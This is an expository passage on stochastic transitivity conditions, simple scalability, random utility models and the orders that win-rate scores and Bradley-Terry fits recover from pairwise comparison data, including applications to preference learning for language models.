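Each example satisfies its own condition and every weaker one, but none of the stronger ones. (The nesting holds for the triple form of SST. The cups of sugar satisfy row dominance but not even weak transitivity, because of their ties.)

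A thought experiment shows why someone might accept moderate transitivity but reject SST. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and picks each half the time. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, but still hesitates between it and the pony. SST requires the child to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, while moderate transitivity requires the child to pick it only at least half the time. Luce and Suppes credit the story to L. J. Savage, and Georgescu-Roegen made the same argument in 1958 with bundles of goods.

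The trouble is that the two bicycles are easy to compare and the bicycle and pony are not. Halff proposed a model in 1976 that takes this into account by dividing the gap in quality by a distance d_ij between the items:

M_ij = F((w_i − w_j) / d_ij)

A small advantage affects the win rate more between similar items than between very different ones. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, d_ik ≤ d_ij + d_jk. He and Natenzon proved that this model, with a strictly increasing F, fits a matrix if and only if the matrix satisfies a slightly stricter version of moderate transitivity. In this version, i must beat k more often than the smaller of the rates at which i beats j and j beats k, unless all three rates are equal.

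One half of the proof is short. If i is better than j and j better than k, the triangle inequality gives

(w_i − w_k) / d_ik ≥ ((w_i − w_j) + (w_j − w_k)) / (d_ij + d_jk).

The right side is a weighted average of the ratio for i over j and the ratio for j over k, so it can't be below the smaller of the two. Without the triangle inequality, the model fits every matrix that satisfies weak transitivity. If all distances are equal, the model becomes a difference model and no longer fits the child's choices.

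We can also compare the conditions by counting the orderings of win probabilities they allow. If four items are in a known order, the higher item is the favourite in every pair, and the six favourites' win probabilities all differ, then those probabilities can be ordered in 720 ways. Weak transitivity allows all 720. By He and Natenzon's calculation, moderate transitivity allows fewer than a quarter of them. SST allows 16, and difference models allow 10. The six orderings allowed by SST but not by difference models all have the pattern of the four cars or its mirror image. The Bradley-Terry model allows the same 10 orderings as difference models in general, so its extra restriction is on the values of the probabilities.

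### Simple scalability

SST matrices can have a number for each item after all, provided that we give up on differences. A matrix satisfies simple scalability if

M_ij = G(u_i, u_j)

for some numbers u_i and some function G that strictly increases in u_i and strictly decreases in u_j. A difference model with a strictly increasing curve is the special case in which G depends only on u_i − u_j. In general, the same gap can matter more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

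Only the order of the numbers u_i is meaningful. Ryan shows that we can replace them with any numbers in the same order and adjust G to give the same win probabilities. For four items, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 always work if any numbers do.

Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that simple scalability is equivalent to "strong stochastic transitivity", but Ryan points out that they used the term for a stricter condition than most authors do. In their version, if M_ij and M_jk are both strictly above 1/2, then M_ik must be strictly greater than either. He and Natenzon build the same strictness into their definition. (Tversky and Russo also assumed that no win probability is 0 or 1, which Ryan shows to be unnecessary.)

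The difference matters for a matrix in which the better item in every pair wins with probability 2/3. This matrix satisfies the ordinary triple condition, and a step-shaped link function generates it. But it isn't simply scalable. Simple scalability requires that if item 2 is better than item 3, item 1 beats item 3 strictly more often than it beats item 2, and here both rates are 2/3.

Weaker forms of scalability match the weaker definitions of SST. Fishburn covered row dominance in 1973 and Ryan the ordinary triple condition. For a finite set of items, the equivalences are:

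| Condition on the win probabilities | Equivalent condition on the scale |
|---|---|
| Row dominance | G never falls as u_i rises and never rises as u_j rises |
| Triple condition | The same, and u_i ≥ u_j exactly when M_ij ≥ 1/2 |
| Strict triple condition | G strictly increases in u_i and strictly decreases in u_j |

The car matrix fails the strict version because cars 1 and 2 beat car 3 equally often. Lowering M_23 from 0.875 to 0.87 and M_24 from 1 to 0.99 fixes this, but the contradiction between the two trips remains. So even simple scalability doesn't guarantee that a difference model fits.

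### Which random utility models satisfy SST

In a random utility model, each item produces a random impression, and the item with the strongest impression wins. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that "All random utility models, including Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, satisfy" SST. This is true under their definition, in which an impression is a fixed score plus noise that is independent and identically distributed across items. But economists often use "random utility model" more broadly. He and Natenzon count any probability distribution over rankings as a random utility model, and many such models violate SST.

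SST holds when the noise terms are independent and identically distributed. Item i wins when w_i + ε_i > w_j + ε_j, that is, when ε_j − ε_i < w_i − w_j. The difference ε_j − ε_i has the same distribution for every pair and is symmetric around zero, so its cumulative distribution function can serve as the link function. The model is therefore a difference model, and every difference model satisfies SST. A lemma in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) gives only the weaker result that these models satisfy weak transitivity.

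Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, avoids the ambiguity by calling this class "IID-RUMs". He also finds a counterpart of row dominance for choices from larger sets. In many of these models, including those with normal or Gumbel noise, a better item is more likely to be chosen than a worse one would be against the same rivals.

Correlated noise can break SST. Suppose the bicycle with the bell, the plain bicycle and the pony have qualities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the child's impression of each varies normally around its quality with standard deviation 1. The impressions of the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.98, since whatever makes the child want one bicycle usually makes the child want the other, and the impression of the pony is independent of both. The difference between the impressions of the two bicycles has a standard deviation of only 0.2,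 compared with 1.41 for the difference between either bicycle and the pony. The bicycle with the bell therefore beats the plain one with probability 0.84, and the plain one beats the pony with probability 0.53. SST requires the bicycle with the bell to beat the pony with probability at least 0.84, but it does so with probability only 0.58.

Normal noise can violate SST, but it satisfies moderate transitivity as long as no two impressions are perfectly correlated. He and Natenzon show this by using the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions as the distance d_ij in Halff's model. If that standard deviation is the same for every pair, SST holds too.

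Independent noise with a different distribution for each item can violate even weak transitivity. Three dice, each with three equally likely faces, are an example. The first has faces 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7. Every die averages 5, so all the qualities are equal, and the rolls are independent. Yet the first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

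Differences between people can have the same effect, even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of readers rank three essays A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a less extreme case from an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. This violates SST, which would require at least 84% for the last pair. But people with fixed rankings would produce the same figures if 58% ranked the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks; 3% KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's; 23% fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat.

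Disagreement between people can't explain every violation. Si shows that no mixture of people who each satisfy simple scalability can produce rates of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, although these rates satisfy weak transitivity. Each such person has M_AC ≥ M_AB + M_BC − 1, and averaging over people preserves the inequality, so when the first two rates are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.8. Disagreement does explain the essay readers' cycle, even though the cycle violates weak transitivity.

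Pooling can also produce a matrix that satisfies SST but fits no difference model. Shah and colleagues show that the car matrix could come from eight buyers, each with a fixed ranking. Four rank the cars 1, 2, 3, 4, two rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, one ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, and one ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4.

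## Why ranking by win rate recovers the underlying order

In the Bradley-Terry model, a better item is more likely than a worse one to beat any given opponent. Its average chance of winning is therefore also higher, so ranking items by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by quality. This argument does not depend on the logistic curve, and a slightly weaker version holds for every matrix that satisfies SST.

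### The proof for a strictly increasing curve

Take a difference model with a strictly increasing link function F, and two items with w_i > w_j. Subtracting the same w_k from both sides gives w_i − w_k > w_j − w_k, and therefore

M_ik > M_jk for every item k.

This also covers the cases k = i and k = j, because F(0) = 1/2 matches the convention that M_ii = 1/2. Summing the inequalities over all n opponents and dividing by n gives τ_i > τ_j.

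For the converse, suppose τ_i > τ_j. If w_i were lower than w_j, then τ_i would be lower than τ_j by the argument above. If w_i and w_j were equal, the two items would have identical rows and therefore equal scores. Both cases contradict the assumption, so w_i > w_j. This elimination works because qualities and win-rate scores are both numbers, so for any two items, either one value is larger or they are equal.

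The four summaries, with scores of 0.714, 0.575, 0.425 and 0.286, illustrate the proof. A's entry exceeds B's in every column of their matrix, by 0.167, 0.167, 0.133 and 0.089. These differences average 0.139, which is the gap between A's score and B's.

We can also write the score as a function of quality:

τ_i = g(w_i), where g(x) = (F(x − w_1) + … + F(x − w_n)) / n

The function g is the same for every item, because each faces the same n opponents, and it increases because F does. The scores therefore preserve the order of the qualities, but they don't preserve the spacing, because g is not linear. The four summaries are equally spaced in quality, while the gaps between their scores are 0.139, 0.150 and 0.139. The distortion is greater at the extremes. If A became a thousand times as strong, its quality would rise from 2.08 to 8.99, but its score would rise only from 0.714 to 0.875, the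 maximum for any of four items.

### The proof under SST

SST gives the items an order instead of qualities. If i is above j in that order, then M_ik ≥ M_jk for every k, and averaging over k gives τ_i ≥ τ_j. An item therefore never scores lower than one ranked below it, but the two may tie because the inequalities are weak.

Such a tie can be broken either way. The n differences M_ik − M_jk are all at least zero, and they add up to zero when the scores are equal. Each difference must then be zero, so the two items have identical rows. Any item between them in the order has the same row too, because each of its entries lies between two equal numbers. We can therefore rearrange the tied items in any way, and the matrix still satisfies SST under the new order.

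Sorting by win-rate score, with ties broken arbitrarily, therefore gives a valid SST order whenever one exists. This makes SST easy to check when the win probabilities are known. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, but an analyst needs to test only the one given by the scores. For the four cars of the previous section, the scores are 0.781, 0.656, 0.344 and 0.219, which recover the cars' order even though no link function fits that matrix.

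Without SST, items with equal scores can have different rows of win probabilities. Rock, paper and scissors all score 1/2, but each beats a different opponent.

The difference between two scores has a simple formula:

τ_i − τ_j = [(2M_ij − 1) + the sum of (M_ik − M_jk) over all other items k] / n

The first term comes from the direct comparison, which counts twice because a win for i is also a loss for j. Under SST, no term is negative when i ranks above j, so i's score exceeds j's by at least (2M_ij − 1)/n. Two items can therefore have equal scores only if each beats the other half the time.

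The gap can be as small as this bound allows. Shah and Wainwright discuss a model in which the higher item in any pair wins with probability 1/2 + γ. Neighbours in the order then do equally well against every third item, and their scores differ by exactly 2γ/n. With 100 items and a win probability of 0.75, the gap is 0.005. The scores still give the correct order, but an analyst who has to estimate them will need many comparisons to recover it.

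*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) rules out ties by defining SST with strict inequalities and assuming that no pair is exactly even. A difference model meets both requirements if its curve is strictly increasing and the qualities come from a continuous distribution, since two items then have the same quality with probability zero. The paper's aim is to pay people for comparisons in a way that rewards honest answers when nobody can check them. The payment relies on the same row-by-row inequality as the proof above. Someone who prefers A to B should expect other people to choose a third item over B more often than over A. The payment therefore rewards an answer in favour of A when another person prefers the third item to B, and penalises it when another person prefers the third item to A.

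### What a flat stretch can hide

The theorem holds even if F is flat in places, as long as F never decreases and is above 1/2 for every positive gap. If w_i > w_j, then M_ij > 1/2, and so τ_i > τ_j by the bound above. For example, if F is a step function under which the better item wins 75% of the time regardless of the gap, any two unequal items still have different scores.

Only a flat stretch around zero can hide a difference in quality. The taster in the previous section can't detect a difference of up to a quarter of a spoonful of sugar. If the only cups contain 0.4 and 0.2 spoonfuls, each wins half the time and both score 0.5. Adding an unsweetened cup separates them, because the taster can tell it from the sweetest cup but not from the middle one. The scores become 0.667, 0.5 and 0.333. If the third cup contains 0.3 spoonfuls instead, all three score 0.5. In general, two items of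 unequal quality tie if, for every opponent, their gaps to that opponent fall on the same flat stretch.

Even then, an item with a higher score has a higher quality, but items with equal scores may now differ in quality.

Flat stretches are common when the analyst estimates the curve from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the qualities and fitting the curve. The second step uses isotonic regression, which finds the best non-decreasing curve by merging neighbouring win rates that are out of order into one flat step. The fitted model can then give two players different qualities and still predict an even match between them. Yamasaki recommends ranking players by win-rate scores calculated from the fitted probabilities rather than by the fitted qualities. This seems right, since a difference in quality that affects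 none of the predictions is not evidence that one player is better. Yamasaki also counts the exact ties as an advantage, because they can show that there is too little data to separate two players.

### Majorities and other averages

The majority order puts i above j if i wins more than half of their direct comparisons. For a strictly increasing curve, M_ij > 1/2 exactly when w_i > w_j, so this order matches the orders by quality and by win-rate score. Under SST, the bound above implies that if i wins a majority against j, then i has a higher win-rate score.

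The reverse can fail because two items that tie in direct comparisons can have different win rates. In an example from the previous section, items 1 and 2 tie, item 1 always beats item 3, and item 2 beats item 3 three times in four. Item 1 scores 0.667 and item 2 scores 0.583 because item 1 does better against item 3.

Shah and colleagues criticise a popular ranking method using a larger version of this matrix, in which a third of the collection replaces each item. The method picks the order that contradicts the fewest observed results. Swapping the first two groups affects only the comparisons between them, where either item is equally likely to win. The method therefore cannot determine which group should come first, however large the groups are, even though their win-rate scores clearly differ.

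A Condorcet winner is an item that wins or ties against every other item by majority. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, use the triple condition to prove that a Condorcet winner also has the highest win-rate score. They compare the winner's row with every other row, entry by entry. Row dominance extends this comparison from the top item to the whole order.

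The result also holds when opponents are not equally likely. Suppose the opponent is item k with probability q_k, and average each row with these weights. If every entry in i's row is at least as large as the corresponding entry in j's row, then i's weighted average is at least as large as j's. Under a strictly increasing curve, a single opponent is enough to recover the order. The win probabilities of the four summaries against D alone are 0.889, 0.800, 0.667 and 0.500, which is the correct order. SST gives a weaker guarantee, since some opponents may not distinguish between two items. Cars 1 and 2 both beat car 4 every time, so comparisons with car 4 alone would leave them tied.

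Every item's win rate must use the same opponent weights, including the weight on a match against itself, which counts as half a win. Suppose the opponent is B with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1. A then scores 0.689 and B scores 0.530. But nobody compares a summary with itself, and without those matches B faces only D, wins 80% of the time and moves ahead of A. Dropping self-matches doesn't change the order when all opponents are weighted equally. Raw win rates can mislead when items face different opponents, and a fitted model may then do better.

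### Noise that leaves the order unchanged

People misread questions and press the wrong button. Suppose this reverses each answer with the same probability ε, whatever the items are. Item i is then the recorded winner if it wins and the answer is recorded correctly, or if it loses and the answer is reversed:

M′_ij = (1 − ε)M_ij + ε(1 − M_ij) = ε + (1 − 2ε)M_ij

Averaging over opponents gives τ′_i = ε + (1 − 2ε)τ_i. When ε is below 1/2, the multiplier 1 − 2ε is positive, so the scores keep their order. At ε = 1/2 every score is 1/2, and above 1/2 the order reverses.

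With ε = 0.1, the scores of the four summaries become 0.671, 0.560, 0.440 and 0.329. All the gaps shrink by a fifth, so it takes more comparisons to detect them. The noisy probabilities no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. A beats B, B beats C and C beats D with probability 0.633 each, so the product rule would give A a 0.837 probability of beating D, but the actual probability is 0.811. The noisy probabilities still follow a difference model with the same qualities and the link function ε + (1 − 2ε)F(t), which runs from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1.

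The same formula appears for a different reason in Akash and colleagues' work on contests between several items where only the overall winner is visible. They extract a pairwise comparison by entering two copies of each of two items. In their model, the winner of a four-way contest is the winner of a comparison between two randomly drawn entrants. A third of the time, the draw picks two copies of the same item, and the result gives no information about which item is better. This has the same effect as reversing one answer in six. Akash and colleagues prove that this preserves the Condorcet winner. Because the formula is a straight line, it also preserves the whole win-rate order.

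Careless people may answer at random instead of reversing their choices. If a share ρ of the answers are coin tosses, half of these are right by luck, so the effect is the same as reversing answers with probability ρ/2. The order of the win probabilities therefore survives any share of random answers below 100%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives a rough idea of what happens with limited data. It replaced some human preference labels with random ones, trained reward models on the resulting data, and tested them on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.757 when half the labels were random, a moderate drop from the noise-free result, and 0.532 when all of them were. The labels were graded preferences rather than simple wins and losses, so the formula applies only approximately.

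A bias towards whichever answer comes first is also harmless if the order of presentation is random. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow one error rate when the first answer should win and another when the second should. They prove that, for training a reward model, this is equivalent to a single error rate for both cases. Suppose readers wrongly choose the first summary 20% of the time when they would otherwise prefer the second, and never make the opposite mistake. If each summary comes first half the time, the win probabilities are the same as if a random 10% of all choices were reversed.

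Errors that depend on the items are more dangerous. Suppose summary A is hard to read, so people reverse their answers 40% of the time in comparisons that include A, and never in other comparisons. A still wins most of its comparisons with each of the others, but with probabilities of only 0.533, 0.560 and 0.578. Its score falls to 0.543 and B's rises to 0.608, so B ranks first. The errors also break SST, because A now beats D less often than B does.

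### What happens without SST

Suppose item 1 beats items 2 and 3 with probability 0.51 each, and item 2 always beats item 3. Moderate transitivity holds, since it requires only that item 1 beat item 3 at least 51% of the time. The scores are:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | win-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.507 |
| Item 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.663 |
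| Item 3 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.330 |

Item 1 beats each of the other two items more than half the time, yet item 2 has a much higher score. In the formula for the difference between their scores, item 1 gains 0.02 from the direct comparison but loses 0.49 because item 2 beats item 3 more often than item 1 does. Akash and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which one item beats all the others narrowly, while another loses narrowly to it and beats the rest by large margins. Pooling the choices of people who disagree can produce such a matrix.

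Win rates can fail in this way even when the items have real qualities. Halff's model divides the gap in quality between two items by the distance between them. Suppose a pony, a bicycle with a bell and a plain bicycle have qualities of 2, 1 and 0. The pony is at distance 25 from both bicycles, and the bicycles are at distance 0.22 from each other. With the logistic curve, a child picks the pony over the bicycle with the bell 51% of the time and over the plain one 52% of the time, but picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time. The pony has the highest quality but scores only 0.51, while the bicycle with the bell scores 0.66 because it is easy to compare with a slightly worse item.

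Without the plain bicycle, the pony would score 0.505 and the remaining bicycle 0.495. Under SST, removing an item can never reverse the order of two others, because row dominance still holds in the remaining matrix.

The same problem arises when the data are margins, such as goal differences, instead of wins. The 2024 supplement to *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* shows that average margins follow the order of the teams under strong transitivity but need not under weak transitivity. For example, team 1 might beat teams 2 and 3 by half a goal each on average, while team 2 beats team 3 by three. Team 1's total margin is then +1, below team 2's +2.5.

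The supplement also calls strong transitivity "equivalent" to the ordering of the averages, but SST is only sufficient for the scores to agree with the majority order, not necessary. In the previous section's example of moderate transitivity, the rates were 0.6 for item 1 over item 2, 0.8 for item 2 over item 3 and 0.7 for item 1 over item 3. These rates violate SST, but the scores are 0.600, 0.567 and 0.333, in the same order as the majorities. Item 1 does worse than item 2 against item 3 by 0.1, but its advantage of 0.2 from the direct comparison outweighs this. With the other two probabilities fixed, the scores agree with the majority order whenever item 1 beats item 3 more than 60% of the time. SST requires every term in the formula to have the right sign, but the order of the scores depends only on the sign of the sum.

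Some disagreements are impossible even without any form of transitivity. The win-rate scores of a collection average 1/2 because each comparison has exactly one winner. An item that loses to every other item by majority scores below 1/2, so it can't come first. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives this argument for the Borda count in voting theory, and an example where the Condorcet winner gets 14 points and another alternative gets 15. By the same reasoning, an item that beats every other item by majority scores above 1/2 and can't come last, though it can come second, as the pony does.

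An analyst who wants the majority order under weak transitivity needs a different method. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, choose the order that maximises the number of observed comparisons it agrees with minus the number it contradicts. If no pair is exactly even, each pair in the correct order adds a positive amount to this total on average, so the true order has the highest expected total. When the child compares each pair once, the expected total is 1.04 with the pony first and 1.00 with the bicycle with the bell first. When each comparison has a winner, this is the method Shah and colleagues criticise, and it works here because the assumptions exclude even pairs. Finding the best order is much harder than counting wins, and in this example the correct order leads by only 0.04.

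When the majority order and the win-rate order disagree, the majority order is not obviously better. We might choose the pony as the child's gift because it would win a vote against each alternative, but its win probabilities are 0.51 and 0.52, and a small change in either could remove its lead. Akash and colleagues cite earlier work in which the item with the best win rate can reflect the underlying preferences better than the Condorcet winner and is more robust to estimation errors. Some item also always has the highest win rate, even when there is no Condorcet winner.

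### Does the order measure quality?

The theorem connects a matrix of win probabilities to an order, but it does not explain why people chose as they did. If readers tend to pick the longer of two summaries, a difference model may fit their choices perfectly with "qualities" that measure length. Ranking by win rate would then order the summaries by length.

Shah and Wainwright avoid the issue by defining one item as ranking above another if its win-rate score is higher, whatever the preference matrix. This gives statistical methods a clear target, but whether that ranking is worth estimating depends on who is comparing the items and what they have been asked.

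Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3, regardless of quality. Such a bias can be undetectable from the comparisons alone. Suppose readers favour the author of summary B enough to multiply B's odds against every opponent by four. The comparisons still follow an exact Bradley-Terry model, but B's strength is 16 instead of 4. The model satisfies the product rule and SST, and B now comes first with a score of 0.749, ahead of A with 0.631. More comparisons by the same readers would only confirm this order, and no test of the model's fit could show whether B ranked first because of its quality or the readers' bias.

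## What order a Bradley-Terry fit returns, when the model is right and when it is wrong

An analyst usually has a list of results, not the win probabilities, and some pairs have been compared far more often than others. The standard method is to fit a Bradley-Terry model and rank the items by their fitted qualities. If the model is true, this gives the right order with enough data under almost any schedule of comparisons. If the model is false, the fitted order depends on the schedule. Balanced comparisons give the win-rate order, which is right under SST, but unbalanced comparisons can give a wrong order even with unlimited data.

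### Expected wins equal observed wins

Let W_ij be the number of times item i beat item j, and let N_ij = W_ij + W_ji be the number of times they met. Writing σ for the logistic function, the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of W_ij log σ(w_i − w_j) over all ordered pairs. At the maximum, its slope with respect to every quality is zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the condition for item i simplifies to

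sum over j of W_ij = sum over j of N_ij σ(ŵ_i − ŵ_j)

where ŵ_i is the fitted quality. The left side is the number of comparisons that item i won, and the right side is the number that the fitted model expects it to win. The two totals must match for every item, but the results of individual pairs need not. In a balanced rock-paper-scissors tournament, for example, three equal qualities satisfy all the equations but predict every pair wrongly.

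Zermelo solved the equations by repeated substitution. In terms of strengths, they become

s_i = (total wins of item i) / (sum over j of N_ij / (s_i + s_j))

The analyst puts any positive strengths into the right side, takes the results as the new strengths, and repeats.

The running example shows what the fit adds to a count of wins. Suppose summary A meets only B, while B meets the weak summary D in 90% of its comparisons and A in the other 10%. If the results match the true probabilities exactly, 300 comparisons give:

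| | comparisons | wins | raw win rate | fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 against B | 20 | 0.667 | 8 |
| B | 30 against A, 270 against D | 226 | 0.753 | 4 |
| D | 270 against B | 54 | 0.200 | 1 |

B has the higher win rate only because it faced easier opponents. The fit corrects for this and recovers the true strengths. If all strengths start at 1, the first round of Zermelo's method gives each item twice its raw win rate, so B leads A by 1.51 to 1.33. The second round accounts for the opponents' strengths, and A moves ahead by 1.89 to 1.49. After five rounds A's estimated strength is 1.80 times B's, and the ratio converges to 2.

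Fang and colleagues describe a rearrangement of the equations, published by Newman in 2023, that usually converges much faster:

s_i = (sum over j of W_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j)) / (sum over j of W_ji / (s_i + s_j))

If we update A, B and D one at a time, this method reaches the exact ratios in the second round. If we update them all at once, it never converges. B's strength alternates between 3.05 and 1, and A and B swap places in the ordering every round. Fang and colleagues warn that simultaneous updates can fail when the items nearly divide into two groups, with comparisons only between the groups. Here A and D form one group and B the other.

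The same correction for opponents matters in contests between language models. *Age of LLM* (2026) ranks models by their points per match in a strategy game. This figure ignores which opponents a model has played, so the benchmark adds a Bradley-Terry fit. But the fit cannot make up for a lack of data, and the confidence intervals of the top three models all overlap.

### When a finite, unique fit exists

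If A had won all 30 comparisons with B, its equation would have no solution, because the expected number of wins is below 30 for any finite gap in quality. Raising A's quality would always raise the likelihood, so a computer would keep raising the quality until it reached some arbitrary stopping point.

A group of items that never loses to items outside it causes the same problem. When we add up the equations for the group, the comparisons within it cancel because each has exactly one winner. The group's expected wins over outside items would then have to equal the number of comparisons with those items, which is impossible.

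Ford proved in 1957 that a finite, unique fit exists if and only if, however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The comparison graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Ford's condition means that this graph is strongly connected, which means that we can follow arrows from any item to any other.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the existence and uniqueness of a finite fit separately and cover other link functions. If the items split into two sets with no comparisons between them, each set may have a finite fit, but the data don't determine the gap between the sets. If the comparison graph is connected, any finite fit is unique whenever the logarithm of the link function is strictly concave, as it is for the logistic and normal curves. The log-likelihood then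 curves downwards in every direction except one, which adds the same constant to all the qualities and leaves their differences unchanged.

A common remedy for an undefeated item is to add information that keeps the fit finite. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) uses a prior on the strengths that has the same effect as giving each item one win and one loss against an imaginary average opponent. If A and B are the only items and A has won all 30 comparisons, the fit then gives A a 98% chance of winning the next one.

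### If the model is true, the schedule doesn't matter

With unlimited data from a true Bradley-Terry model, item i beats item j in a share σ(w_i − w_j) of their comparisons. The true qualities therefore make i's expected wins against j equal its observed wins, whatever the number of comparisons N_ij. They thus solve the likelihood equations under any schedule, and if the comparison graph is connected, they are the only solution up to an added constant.

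In real data, the number of items may grow along with the number of comparisons. Earlier theory for this case often assumed that the comparisons were spread fairly evenly over the items. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the largest error in any item's estimated quality still shrinks to zero under general fixed comparison schedules.

### If the model is false, balance still gives the win-rate order

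Now let the true matrix M be any matrix of win probabilities, and suppose that every pair meets equally often. The common number of comparisons cancels from the likelihood equations. With unlimited data, adding 1/2 to both sides for item i against itself and dividing by n gives

τ_i = (σ(ŵ_i − ŵ_1) + … + σ(ŵ_i − ŵ_n)) / n

The right side is the same increasing function of ŵ_i for every item, so the fitted qualities rank the items in the same order as the win-rate scores, with the same ties.

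The proof requires only that M have a finite fit. Under SST, win-rate scores follow the true order, so the fitted qualities do too. For example, a balanced fit to the four cars predicts the wrong win probabilities but ranks the cars correctly. The fitted model is the Bradley-Terry model with the same win-rate scores as the true matrix. Aldous and Kolesnik showed that such a model exists in all but extreme cases.

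The same algebra applies to finite data, with observed win rates in place of M. When every pair of players has met equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the players by their number of wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for training on human comparisons, and also allows a penalty on large qualities, which keeps the fit finite. The penalty adds a multiple of ŵ_i to the right side, which still increases with ŵ_i, so the order is unchanged. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves the same result for Elo ratings. After each game, Elo moves both players' ratings in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted win probability. This is a small step uphill on the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, so with many games and shrinking steps the ratings approach the fit.

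A balanced Bradley-Terry fit orders items by win rate because it uses the logistic curve. With another link function F, each pair's term in the likelihood equation is multiplied by F′/(F(1 − F)). This weight is constant for the logistic curve, but for the normal curve it grows with the gap in quality, so surprising results in uneven pairs count for more. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 in 60% of comparisons and item 3 in 79%, while item 2 beats item 3 in 98%. Item 1 has the higher win-rate score, 0.630 against 0.627, so a balanced Bradley-Terry fit puts it first, but a balanced fit of Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve, puts item 2 first.

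Even a correct win-rate order may not be the order the analyst wants. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with two policies, which are programs that choose actions in a task and receive a score between 0 and 1. The first scores 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for a mean of 0.7. The second scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.85. The first policy wins 70% of their comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it higher however much data there is. The fit correctly identifies the policy more likely to win, but comparisons don't record the size of each win. When scores are available on a shared scale, ranking policies by mean score avoids this problem.

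### Pairs made of two independent draws

The balance condition can be relaxed. Suppose we draw both items of each pair independently from the same distribution, in which item i has probability q_i. A language model that writes two answers to the same question produces pairs in this way, and its more common answers appear in more comparisons. Items i and j then meet in proportion to q_i q_j. The factor q_i appears in every term of item i's equation and cancels, leaving

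sum over j of q_j M_ij = sum over j of q_j σ(ŵ_i − ŵ_j)

The right side is again the same increasing function of ŵ_i for every item. The left side is a weighted win rate in which every item faces the same mix of opponents, so the fit ranks items by these weighted win rates. Under SST, this order is correct for any nonzero probabilities q_i, because an item whose row dominates another's also has the higher weighted average.

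*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry likelihood but no separate reward model. In DPO, the fitted quality of a response measures how far training raises its probability relative to a reference model. The paper proves that the order is right under strong transitivity for a related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), whose fitted scores are the weighted win rates. By the equation above, the same holds for DPO.

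Without SST, the draw probabilities can decide the order. In an example from the previous section, item 1 beats items 2 and 3 with probability 0.51 each, and item 2 always beats item 3. The fit puts item 1 first only if item 3 makes up less than 2% of the draws. Chen and colleagues construct weakly transitive matrices for which some choice of q puts the best response in any given position except the last. They state this for IPO, but it also holds for the Bradley-Terry fit because both methods rank by the same weighted win rates.

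### Pareto efficiency and monotonicity

Some guarantees apply to any schedule, because they concern the counts of wins and losses directly. Suppose item a has beaten item b more often than it has lost to b, and against every other item a has more wins and fewer losses than b has. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a maximum likelihood fit then never ranks a below b if the link function is strictly increasing. They call this property Pareto efficiency, after the economic principle that a group should prefer one option to another if every member does.

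To prove this by contradiction, suppose the fit gave b a higher quality than a. Swapping their qualities would make the more frequent result in their direct comparisons the more probable one. It would also give the higher quality to a, which has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other item. Both changes raise the likelihood, so the original qualities were not the best fit.

The swap also works if some of these counts are equal, as long as at least one inequality is strict. Under SST with balanced comparisons and unlimited data, a higher item has at least as many wins against every opponent as a lower item, and no more losses. Thurstone's model and other models with a unique fit therefore also give the right order in this case, although their orderings need not follow the win rates in general.

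Monotonicity means that if a beats b once more and nothing else changes, a's fitted quality cannot fall relative to any other item's, and b's cannot rise. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this for strictly increasing, differentiable link functions whose logarithm is concave, including the logistic and normal curves. They point out that this gives people a reason to take part, since an answer in favour of a can only help a.

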